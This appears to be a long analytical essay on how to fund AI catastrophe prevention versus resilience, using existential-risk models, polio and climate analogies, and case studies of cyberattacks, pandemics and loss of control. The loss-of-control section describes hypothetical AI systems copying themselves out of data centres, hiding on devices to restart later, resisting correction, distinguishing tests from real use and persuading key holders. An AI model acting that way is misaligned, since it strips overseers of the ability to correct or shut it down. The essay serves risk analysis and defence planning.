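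Suppose someone can halve the risk in this century but leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. At *q* = 20 percent, this raises the chance of surviving the century by 10 percentage points. Surviving is worth *v*/*q*, or 5*v*, which is this century's value plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is 10 percent of 5*v*, or half of *v*. At *q* = 2 percent, the chance rises by only 1 point, but surviving is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again half of *v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the risk. Even eliminating the risk for a whole century is worth only one century of human life, because the risk returns in the next century.

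This limit does not apply to protection that lasts longer. Removing all risk for *N* centuries is worth *N* × *v*. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every century is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*q*. If the risk is 20 percent, a 10 percent cut in every century is worth five-ninths of a century's value, compared with a tenth if the cut lasts for one century. If the risk is 2 percent, the permanent cut is worth ten times as much, while the one-century cut is still worth a tenth of a century's value. As with the generator, a lasting effect is worth most when the terminal risk that could cut it short is small.

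Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in one-year steps, which allows for effects that last less than a century. For an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the yearly risk, the table compares effects of different lengths with one that lasts a single year. In the right-hand column, the risk is high for a century and low afterwards.

| How long the effect lasts | Risk stays constant | Risk falls after a century |
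|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 |
| 50 years | 47 | 50 |
| 500 years | 302 | 117 |
| 2,000 years | 443 | 176 |

Up to 50 years, an effect that lasts ten times as long is worth about ten times as much in either case. After that, each extra year adds less value. The figures for constant risk fit a rate of about 0.22 percent a year, at which humanity would last about 450 years on average, so an effect lasting 2,000 years mostly covers years that humanity would probably not reach. The gains shrink sooner in the other column because much less danger remains after the first century.

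Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects last longer than 50 years. Political and technological change weakens them, and somebody else would probably have done the same thing eventually. If an action lowers risk for ten years but another group would have taken it four years later anyway, much of that reduction is not due to the first group. The same discount applies to generators, since a hospital given one by a foundation might have bought its own a few years later.

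*Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, a forum essay, argues that disarmament treaties and most other present efforts will fade over some decades, while institutions built to care about future generations might keep the risk low for much longer. The essay puts only about 60 percent confidence in the claim that most efforts are temporary, and it gives no example of an institution that has kept risk low in this way. One commenter objected to the assumption that the risk stays constant. A constant risk of 50 percent a century would leave humanity roughly a 1 in 10^3000 chance of lasting a million years, and nobody can justify being that sure of doom. If there is a reasonable chance that the risk settles at a very low level, most of the expected value of the future lies in that case, and getting through the present century is again worth a great deal.

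Thorstad's model leads to the same conclusion once it includes a time of perils. Cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* if the risk never falls. If the risk drops to 0.1 percent after two centuries, the same cut is worth 16*v*. The value falls to 2.8*v* if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and to 0.4*v* if it lasts twenty. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, compares a person who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying over one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, while the second has almost no chance of surviving the year and would do better to enjoy it.

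A longer danger therefore makes a generator more valuable against attacks that people survive, but it makes preventing an extinction this year less valuable because it shortens the future that humanity can expect. Protection against extinction need not last to be valuable. If testers prevent one catastrophe just before the danger ends, a single year's work lets humanity survive long afterwards.

### Jones's one-time risk

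In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

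That is the most people should pay if the money removed the whole risk, which it will not. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If people care only about their own lives, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. If they also value one future generation the size of their own, the best annual spending rises to 29.5 percent of output.

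Other assumptions give very different answers. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share falls to 5.9 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. Jones's August 2025 slides make a more cautious claim, that spending a third of 1 percent of output, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. *What's the Price Tag for Preventing an AI Apocalypse?* (Gilson, 2026) reports a higher minimum of 1 percent, or more than $310 billion.

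In this model, people spend for *T* years, the risk strikes once at the end, and the survivors never face it again. Jones calls *T* the "time of perils", but it is the wait before a single, momentary danger. The last two columns below follow from Jones's results.

| Wait before the risk strikes | Best spending, share of a year's output | Total over the wait, in years of output | Part of the removable risk that spending removes |
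|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.9% | 0.85 | 44% |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 1.58 | 67% |
| 20 years | 10.2% | 2.04 | 76% |

A longer wait before the risk arrives lowers yearly spending but raises the total. Yearly spending falls because people can spread the cost over more years, and because Jones scales down the value of the lives at stake, since a 40-year-old who expects another 40 years has only 30 left if the risk arrives ten years later. These results don't show how a funder should respond to a danger that keeps coming back.

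Two features of the model produce its large numbers. First, ten years of spending on safety buys people the rest of a lifetime free of AI risk, with no further spending. Second, a dollar spent in the first year counts exactly as much as one spent in the tenth, so protection never wears out before the risk strikes, and it has no use afterwards. The model therefore does not distinguish lasting protection from yearly protection, because both stop being useful at the same time.

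Suppose instead that a new 1 percent risk arrived every decade. A selfish 40-year-old would value survival almost as much, since three more such risks would reduce the 30 years they expect to have left by only about 1 percent. If each new generation of AI systems made the old safety work useless, people would have to spend roughly the same amount again every ten years. If the work carried over, one decade's spending would also reduce the later risks, so it would make sense to spend more on that kind of work at the start.

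## When does a longer danger favour resilience over prevention?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their advice to fund prevention, response and resilience together on a short formula. The chance *p* that a given threat leads to human extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then grows to global scale, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g*, and resilience, in the narrow sense these researchers use, lowers *e*.

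Halving any one of the three factors halves *p*, so the advice to funders is to ask which factor they can halve the most times. Percentage points are a poor guide. For example, if *g* is 20 percent and *e* is 10 percent, taking five points off *g* removes a quarter of the risk, while taking five points off *e* removes half of it.

A probability close to 100 percent may be much harder to halve than a small one. A large asteroid that caused a catastrophe would very likely cause a global one, so the researchers would spend nothing on containing the damage and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For an AI system that hunted down survivors, *e* would be near 100 percent, so by the same reasoning the money should go to the other two layers.

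Larger budgets should cover more layers because each layer gets harder to improve as money goes into it. Suppose prevention can halve *c* for $10 million, halve it again for another $20 million and a third time for another $40 million, while resilience can halve *e* for $30 million. A funder with $30 million should spend it all on prevention, which cuts the risk to a quarter. A funder with $60 million should split it equally between prevention and resilience, which cuts the risk to an eighth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot.

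A longer danger can therefore affect the split indirectly. It makes lasting protection against survivable failures worth more, which justifies a larger budget, and the extra money will tend to go to layers the smaller budget left out. In the example that layer is resilience, but it would be prevention if the costs were reversed.

### Length alone does not change the balance

If *c* is 10 percent a year, *g* is 20 percent and *e* is 10 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.2 percent a year.

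| Length of the danger | Chance of extinction | After halving *c* | After halving *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 500 years | 63.2% | 39.4% | 39.4% |

The last two columns are the same in every row because the yearly risk depends only on the product of the three factors. The same is true of smaller failures. The hospital that saves $500,000 a year by halving the damage from attacks would save just as much every year by halving their frequency. A hospital that one large bill would bankrupt has a good reason to prefer less damaging attacks to less frequent ones, but that reason applies even when the danger is short.

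One objection is that the formula counts only extinction, and that layers used often deserve more money than layers society may never need. With the numbers above, about ten catastrophes happen in a century, two of them global. Halving *c* prevents five of them, including one of the global ones. Halving *e* lowers the risk of extinction by just as much but prevents none of them. Anyone who also cares about the victims of catastrophes short of extinction should therefore favour prevention first and response second.

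The objection is sound for shelters and other last-resort measures. It is much weaker for hospital generators, which limit the harm in all ten catastrophes, not just the rare one that threatens everybody. The objection also doesn't depend on how long the danger lasts, because a longer danger multiplies the number of catastrophes on both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, call lowering the probability of a loss "self-protection" and reducing its size "self-insurance", which correspond to prevention and resilience. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the terms to whole countries, using an imaginary island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The island can also store food. To have 100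 tonnes ready for each flood, it must put aside 100 tonnes in every dry year with no dikes, 20 tonnes with the low dikes and 10 tonnes with the high ones.

Prevention thus makes resilience cheaper, which the layer formula leaves out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have not considered interactions between layers. A ministry that ignores this link and looks only at the harm floods do can wrongly conclude that it has no reason to build dikes, because if the stores cover the whole loss, the islanders eat as well in flood years as in dry ones. Ihori and McGuire conclude that without coordination, self-insurance will push out self-protection completely. Food stores cannot replace people who drown, so a real ministry would have more reason to build dikes than the one in the model.

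### When time favours resilience

A longer danger changes the balance between prevention and resilience only if something else changes over the years, such as the cost of prevention. That cost rises as more developers become able to build powerful models, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Small teams that have a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

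Suppose it costs $1 million a year per developer to halve the chance of a dangerous release. That is $3 million a year with three developers and $29 million with 29. Hospital backups cost the same however many developers there are. Prevention may be the better buy if the danger lasts three years, because few developers would have time to catch up, but the backups are probably better if it lasts thirty.

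This is an argument against relying on developers, which is only one form of prevention. The cost of screening DNA orders rises with the number of DNA manufacturers, not the number of AI companies, so a funder who gives up on controlling developers could still fund prevention by paying for screening. Bernardi and colleagues also note that rules covering only the most capable current models may remain feasible, since they apply to fewer companies. Older capabilities would then spread freely, and society would have to adapt to them.

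Resilience also gains from a longer danger if it wears out more slowly than prevention. Generators have a second advantage, that they help in ordinary power cuts too, but it counts for less relative to prevention the longer the danger lasts. Suppose a generator avoids a loss of *B* a year from attacks and another *B* a year from power cuts, which never stop. With the same 3 percent discount rate and 2 percent depreciation as before, it is worth 24*B* if the attacks end at a rate of 20 percent a year and 40*B* if they go on forever. A training method that prevents the attacks and wears out at the same rate is worth 4*B* in the first case and 20*B* in the second. The generator is worth six times as much as the training method in the short danger but only twice as much in the endless one.

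Covering several hazards is therefore a good reason to buy resilience, but that reason is strongest when the AI danger may be brief. A long danger does give broad protection one extra advantage, because more kinds of unforeseen failure will have time to appear. A backup generator works whatever cut the power, while a test for hacking skills catches only what the testers thought to look for. Nobody knows how much this advantage is worth.

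A longer danger also leaves more time to use what people learn from failures. Suppose hospitals learn enough from each attack to make the next one 10 percent less damaging. This learning reduces total damage by 5 percent over two attacks, about 35 percent over ten, and about 80 percent over fifty.

The lessons may be about prevention rather than resilience. Bernardi and colleagues give the fall in pedestrian deaths as an example of a society adapting to a new technology. Deaths fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, which work largely by preventing collisions. Resilience keeps a failure small enough that somebody survives to learn from it, and they may well learn how to prevent the next one. The 10 percent figure also depends on the assumption that lessons from one AI model still hold for its successor, which may not be true.

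Finally, a longer danger could favour resilience because a second disaster might strike before society has recovered from the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they crashed, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

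In the earlier example, global catastrophes occur at 2 percent a year. The chance that another arrives before recovery is complete is 18 percent if recovery takes ten years and 10 percent if it takes five. Shortening recovery from ten years to five doesn't reduce this risk if the danger will end within five years, so a longer danger does make resilience more useful here. But prevention helps even more, because it makes both the first and the second catastrophe rarer. Halving the recovery time roughly halves the number of double disasters, while halving the frequency of catastrophes cuts it to about a quarter.

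### When time favours prevention

The case for prevention is strongest when it can end the danger. Doctors recorded the last natural case of smallpox in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries could then stop routine vaccination. The eradication campaign still protects everyone born since, and the remaining costs are for guarding laboratory samples and keeping a vaccine reserve, which is a form of resilience.

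Polio has been harder to eradicate. Between 1988 and 2007, the eradication campaign cut cases by 99 percent at a cost of more than $4 billion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Eradicating polio better option than control* (2007). But the virus still circulated in parts of India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Afghanistan, and some people suggested settling for control. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2007), in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, modelled the effects of control over 20 years.

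| Control policy | Discounted cost over 20 years | Paralytic cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than $3.5 billion | About 200,000 |
| Enough vaccination to keep cases low | About $10 billion | About 1,500 |

They found that eradication, if technically achievable, would lead to fewer cases and lower total costs than control, even if finishing it cost several billion dollars more.

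This conclusion depends on how long control would otherwise be needed. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $10 billion over 20 years is about $670 million a year. Ten years of control at that price would cost $5.7 billion in today's money, and control forever would cost $22 billion. Suppose a final push to eradicate the virus costs an extra $8 billion and ends the need for control if it succeeds. Counting only money, a health ministry that expected polio to disappear by itself in ten years should reject the push even if success were certain, while one that expected polio to last forever should pay for it if the chance of success were above 36 percent.

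The condition about technical achievability turned out to matter. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens warned that even small cuts in vaccination could lead to large outbreaks, and that a "wavering commitment" would mean failing to eradicate the virus, at a higher total cost and with many more cases. In 2025, eighteen years after their analysis, wild polio was still paralysing children in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Even so, the campaign has probably been worthwhile. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (2016) cites an estimate of $40–50 billion in net benefits between 1988 and 2035 for 104 countries, plus a side benefit of at least $17 billion from giving out vitamin A during the vaccination rounds.

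Controlling polio and eradicating it are both prevention, so comparing them shows that a longer danger favours lasting prevention over yearly prevention, but is weaker evidence about resilience. The comparison also shows that a long danger makes it more valuable to end the need for any protection, including resilience measures such as generators. For AI, the closest equivalent to eradication might be a training method that every developer adopted and that kept working on later models. That would be harder to achieve than eradicating polio, because developers try to build more capable models every few months, and a single developer who refused to adopt the method could undo much of the benefit.

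Climate policy is a more direct comparison, since it involves a choice between cutting emissions and adapting. *AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) adds adaptation as a separate choice to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. In its best plan, adaptation avoids a third of the damage on average. Avoiding the first 15 percent costs very little, but the cost then rises steeply, so the plan also includes emission cuts. Because the climate responds slowly to those cuts, adaptation accounts for most of the avoided damage until about 2100, and emission cuts account for most of it after that.

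de Bruin and colleagues did not vary how long climate change lasts, but they did vary how much people care about distant years, by running the model with discount rates of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 percent. This is a reasonable substitute, since in the formula *B*/(*r* + *d* + *h*) a lower discount rate raises the value of lasting protection just as a lower chance of the danger ending does. At the lowest rate, money moved from adaptation to emission cuts. They also point out that governments with a short view may spend too much on adaptation and too little on prevention.

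The finding that a longer danger favours prevention depends a good deal on one assumption. In this version of the model, adaptation protects only during the decade in which people pay for it, which is roughly true of air conditioning but quite wrong for sea walls. Emission cuts help for generations because greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long, so the model in effect compares lasting prevention with short-lived resilience.

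Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues (2011), in *Plan or React*, corrected this by letting governments buy two kinds of adaptation. "Stock" adaptation, such as sea walls and irrigation systems, gives lasting protection, while "flow" adaptation, such as changing crops or treating illness, is done year by year. They ran two models, AD-WITCH and a newer version of AD-DICE. When they lowered the rate at which people discount future welfare from 3 percent to 0.1 percent, adaptation spending shifted towards measures with delayed benefits, including sea walls and investments in a region's general ability to adapt. A lower discount rate therefore favours lasting adaptation, as well as emission cuts, over short-lived adaptation.

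That still leaves open how to shift money between lasting prevention and lasting resilience. *Catastrophic risk, precautionary abatement, and adaptation transfers* (Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna, 2014) also used AD-WITCH, and found that lower discounting raised spending on both under a risk of climate catastrophe. A Copenhagen Consensus Center summary of related work reports that emission cuts prevail if the discount rate is low, and that adaptation brings larger benefits for its cost when countries also cut emissions. On balance, the climate models favour prevention when the horizon is long, mainly because carbon dioxide accumulates. It is less clear that stopping one dangerous AI model has such a lasting effect, since another company may release a similar one within months.

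Bosello and colleagues' main result concerns failures whose damage preparation cannot reduce. They assumed that regions do not cooperate on climate, and that a catastrophe would cost each region 25 percent of its output, with a 16 percent chance of occurring at 3°C of warming. Without the catastrophe in the model, regions hardly cut emissions, because each would pay the full cost of its cuts and share the benefit with everyone else. Adding the catastrophe lowered emissions in 2100 from 84 to 58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and adaptation spending caught up with spending on emission cuts in 2085 instead of 2050.

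The shift toward prevention results partly from the researchers' assumption that adaptation does nothing against the catastrophe, which in their model is a severe recession that the regions survive. The same reasoning applies most strongly to terminal failures. If an AI system that kills everyone has a 1 percent chance of emerging each year, the chance over a century is 63 percent, and resilience measures such as hospital generators will not lower it.

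## Which AI failures could a society survive?

Resilience spending is useful only if someone is left to use what it bought, so a funder needs some way to tell survivable failures from terminal ones in advance. One test is whether people could still notice that something had gone wrong, act against it and restore what they had lost. A failure is terminal if it permanently removes any of these abilities, and otherwise survivable, however bad it is.

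A society can survive an AI failure if its people can restore functions such as electricity, medical care and a government they can replace. By this standard, a society could survive a disaster that kills millions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a recovered civilisation need not have today's institutions or technology. They also want separate evidence for each step between a first failure and a permanent loss. For example, evidence that AI could black out a country does not show that the country could never restore its power.

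Bernardi and colleagues sort measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. If the first harm is a break-in or an outbreak, avoidance and defence count as prevention, while remedy covers response and resilience. Whether a society survives a failure depends mostly on remedy, because avoidance and defence only make failures rarer.

There is little evidence that any of these measures work against AI. Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Routines for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Few researchers have evaluated any of the measures in an AI setting, and most of the evidence below comes from disasters that did not involve AI.

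### A large cyberattack

If criminals used an AI model to find flaws in the software behind a country's power grid and hospitals, and shut both down, people would notice immediately. Whether they could act and restore services would depend on what still worked without the network.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest avoiding attacks through international agreements that make it easier to track down and prosecute attackers, and defending against them by using AI to find and repair weak points before attackers find them. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and it is still uncertain which side gains more.

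The main remedies are simple. Operators can divide a network into segments, so that they can cut off the infected part while backup systems keep essential services running. They can then rebuild that part from offline copies without paying a ransom. Cities can also rehearse restarting the grid.

The best evidence for remedies of this kind comes from Ukraine, where operators switched the grid to manual control after Russian attacks disrupted its digital components. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of what makes places resilient to global catastrophes, concludes that countries with older grids may cope better, because modern grids are less likely to have a manual mode. Modernising a grid can therefore unintentionally make an attack harder to survive. Keeping the manual controls, and some staff who know how to use them, is probably one of the cheaper remedies.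 Engineers also need to talk to each other to restart a grid, so the review suggests backup communications such as shortwave radio.

Ukraine's experience is little guide to a blackout that covers a continent for months. Such a blackout would interrupt fertiliser production, food storage and transport, and cities would run short first because they depend on constant deliveries. Jehn and colleagues expect harvests to stay at about the current level in regions where farmers use little fertiliser. Many people would die, but even then the survivors could probably rebuild.

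### An engineered pandemic

If a terrorist group designs a virus with AI's help, avoidance means screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and checking who the customers are. Defence could include cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, which may keep a release from becoming an outbreak. The remedies are early detection, contact tracing, quarantine, border closures and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, which must be replaced when they expire.

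The evidence for Covid-19 is much better than for the other cases. Jehn and colleagues report that in 2020–2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while other places had 166.5 more. In a country of 50 million, those rates would mean about 1,000 fewer deaths than normal with such a policy and 83,000 more without it.

Some of that difference is geography. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 194.3 in other places, and longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths only on islands. China and Western Australia are not islands but also limited the harm for long periods, so good organisation can make up for some of the geographic disadvantage. Trust in government and low corruption were also associated with fewer deaths, and health ministries cannot create either quickly.

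A virus deadlier than Covid-19 would be a harder test, because electricity and food supplies would also fail if enough people were too frightened to go to work. Protective equipment for power station staff might then save as many lives as hospital beds. Some societies contained Covid-19, but that does not show they could contain a virus designed to spread.

### Measuring whether a country could cope

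The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is meant to assess how prepared a country is before a disaster happens. It groups indicators under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a disaster, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install security updates. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as rules on screening DNA orders. Many of these indicators are hard to measure directly, so the framework uses substitutes. For example, it suggests counting a country's users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a substitute for counting its cybersecurity professionals.

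Applying the framework to Australia gave results that were hard to interpret, because a country can rank above others and still be unprepared. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 percent of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024. On the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, Australia came second for its handling of research that could be misused, but it scored only 50 percent and did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it.

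The designers did not try to give Australia an overall score in this exploratory trial. They found it hard to judge whether the country was resilient enough, because they had not defined adequate resilience or collected comparable data for other countries. The trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. The designers considered adding loss of control over AI, but judged the existing definitions too undeveloped to support measurement.

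It is also unclear whether good scores would predict good outcomes. Jehn and colleagues found that the health index was generally a good predictor of excess deaths from Covid-19, especially outside islands, which did better than their scores suggested. But nobody has a comparable check for failures caused by AI.

### Many small accidents

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The adapted version includes the accumulation of small accidents in offices, hospitals and infrastructure, a danger the original left out.

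A society can survive each such accident, but it may be slow to notice a pattern. A hospital, a supplier and a bank could each record a minor error without learning that the same fault caused all three. Bernardi and colleagues suggest sharing incident reports so that institutions can identify the pattern. New problems can appear when agents interact, so testing each agent beforehand would not be enough.

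Companies can avoid some accidents by keeping agents out of critical work, and defend against others by having a person approve important actions. The remedies Simons and colleagues list include monitoring tools that alert users when they need to step in, and customer support during an incident. They looked for such measures in Microsoft's public documents, which can show what a company offers its customers but not whether those customers have fewer accidents.

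*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. For AI agents, a company could limit how many decisions they make per minute, or install a switch that disconnects them if the switch itself breaks. These measures are cheap and familiar, but their record comes from markets and reactors, and agents may fail in ways a preset threshold doesn't catch.

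A small fault can cause widespread damage when many organisations depend on the same supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and telecommunications, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. A fault in one AI model could cause similar disruption if thousands of businesses ran their agents on it.

Road traffic is an encouraging precedent. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped to cut pedestrian deaths, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that total road deaths began to fall around 1970, helped also by seatbelts and airbags, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But the cause of a car crash is usually much easier to identify than an AI agent's part in a hospital's error.

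Society could become unable to survive these accidents if people lost the ability to do the work themselves. A hospital whose pharmacists have forgotten how to order drugs cannot simply switch off its agents. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work does not necessarily mean permanently losing control, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. A hospital could check whether its staff can still do the work by running a ward without agents for a day, much as it tests a generator.

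### Loss of control

The glossary of the report by Bengio and colleagues describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a bounded loss of control from a strict one, which is permanent and affects every nation. Ross Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. A society could survive only the first kind.

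A damaging failure might begin when an AI system copies itself out of its developer's data centre. For a short time, people could still identify the computers it depended on. Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly drastic steps, from isolating one facility to cutting off networks and, as a last resort, shutting down electricity supplies. That last step would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so the plan includes preparing society for it.

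Restoring services might be harder than stopping the system. It could have hidden parts of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it once the authorities relax the restrictions. If engineers reconnected the network too early, they would have to stop the system again.

People could also lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand over more decisions to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest avoiding this by limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. One defence would be to require a person to approve certain decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for nuclear launches. The remedy would be for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from positions of power, much as competition authorities act against companies. This would work only while the agencies are more powerful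 than the systems.

None of these plans has a track record against a highly capable AI system. The series of emergency steps comes from nuclear strategy, and the other proposals rest on similar analogies.

### Would there be a second try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that planning to recover from a superintelligence with the wrong goals is futile. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", they write, as quoted in *More Was Possible*, a critical review by Collier. Engineers normally succeed by learning from failures, but such a system would be able to stop anyone from correcting it, and would probably kill everyone because keeping humans alive would not serve its purposes. Methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on the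 first one capable of doing this, and nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

If this is right, all spending on the worst AI danger should go to prevention. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that nobody should build such a system. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) restated the argument, and readers in the discussion below it tried to define what counts as one try. One reader called a try critical if the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid seen years ahead sets a deadline, since people can launch a deflection mission, watch it fail and launch another. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody would know whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

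Critics reply that people will catch dangerous behaviour earlier, in weaker systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects to learn a lot from trial and error before the critical try. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it. Collier argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if quite fast, there will be more than one try. She also notes that the *AI 2027* scenario predicts several competing systems becoming more capable and power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. Yudkowsky denies that the argument needs a sudden jump in ability, and *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal to her review, also disputes her point.

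Yudkowsky's defenders accept that people will learn something from weaker systems, but say the question is whether they will learn enough. One compared the critics to somebody who is asked whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. The comparison is a fair defence of the narrow claim that there will be a critical try, but it doesn't show that the try is likely to fail. That depends on how much of what people learn carries over.

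Gruetzemacher replies that even a superintelligence needs electricity, computers and some way to act in the physical world, so people could limit what it is able to do instead of trying to outwit it. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from a facility under human control. Power plants could have shutdown controls that nobody can override remotely. Such measures are meant to make it possible, though costly, to survive failures that a society otherwise could not. They might also deter an AI system from trying to seize control, although one that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

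This reply depends on the limits holding. Gruetzemacher assumes that systems which are secure today would remain secure against a superintelligence, but a flaw in the cryptography would make that assumption false. A single country that sold robots without the check could undo much of the benefit. A system that could not break the cryptography might still persuade the people who hold the keys to help it.

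An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the disagreement. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a highly capable system. In 70 percent of those cases nothing could stop it, and in the other 30 percent an emergency response works half the time. The chance of a terminal failure is then 8.5 percent. Preparations that raised the response's success rate from 50 to 90 percent would lower that chance to 7.3 percent, a cut of about a seventh. If the system were unstoppable in every case, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the preparations would not lower the chance at all.

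Some of this can be tested. Developers could record in advance which safety methods they expect to work unchanged on their next model, then publish the results. If the methods regularly failed with each new generation, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, while a long run of correct predictions would support their critics. Evidence on whether people catch bad behaviour early would also help. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which is worrying because dangerous abilities can then more easily go unnoticed.

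Drills could test the claims about reach by having engineers try to shut down a power plant or a fleet of robots while an AI system tried to stop them. If the engineers lost to a present-day system, they would certainly be unready for a superintelligence. A win would be weaker evidence of readiness, because a superintelligence might find a method nobody had thought of. Until the critical try, drills will therefore probably give better evidence of unreadiness than of readiness, which is a good reason to keep most of the money for this danger in prevention.

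The argument that society gets only one try applies only to the most extreme of these failures, so a funder who accepts it can still buy generators to prepare for the others. The last column below is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has directly compared the costs of these measures.

| Failure | Is it survivable? | Where money helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes, if essential services can run without the network | Resilience: manual controls, offline backups, practice in restarting the grid |
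| AI-assisted engineered pandemic | Probably, if it resembles Covid-19; uncertain for a much deadlier virus | Response: early detection and containment, with DNA screening as prevention |
| Many small accidents by AI agents | Yes, while people can still do the work themselves | Response: circuit breakers and shared incident reports |
| Loss of control over a system that people can still contain | Yes, at a very high cost | Response: planned shutdowns, and a society prepared to live through them |
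| Loss of control over a superintelligence that nobody can stop | No | Prevention |

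## How do organisations and countries recover when prevention fails?

A hospital with strong recovery capacity can be treating most of its patients by the evening of a cyberattack, while one with little capacity can be turning ambulances away for a month after the same attack. Recovery capacity limits how far service drops, keeps a minimum running for patients who cannot wait, and shortens the time until everything works again.

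### Counting the days lost

Michel Bruneau and colleagues, engineers who study earthquakes, proposed a way in 2003 to put the depth and the length of a disruption into one number. Plot service as a share of normal from the day of the disaster until full recovery, and measure the area between that line and the normal level. If *Q*(*t*) is the share of normal service on day *t*, the loss is

loss = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

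Suppose a hospital's service falls to 40 percent of normal and recovers steadily over ten days. On a graph, the shortfall is a triangle 0.6 high and ten days long, so the hospital loses ½ × 0.6 × 10, or three days of normal service. Either recovering in five days or falling only to 70 percent would halve the loss to 1.5 days.

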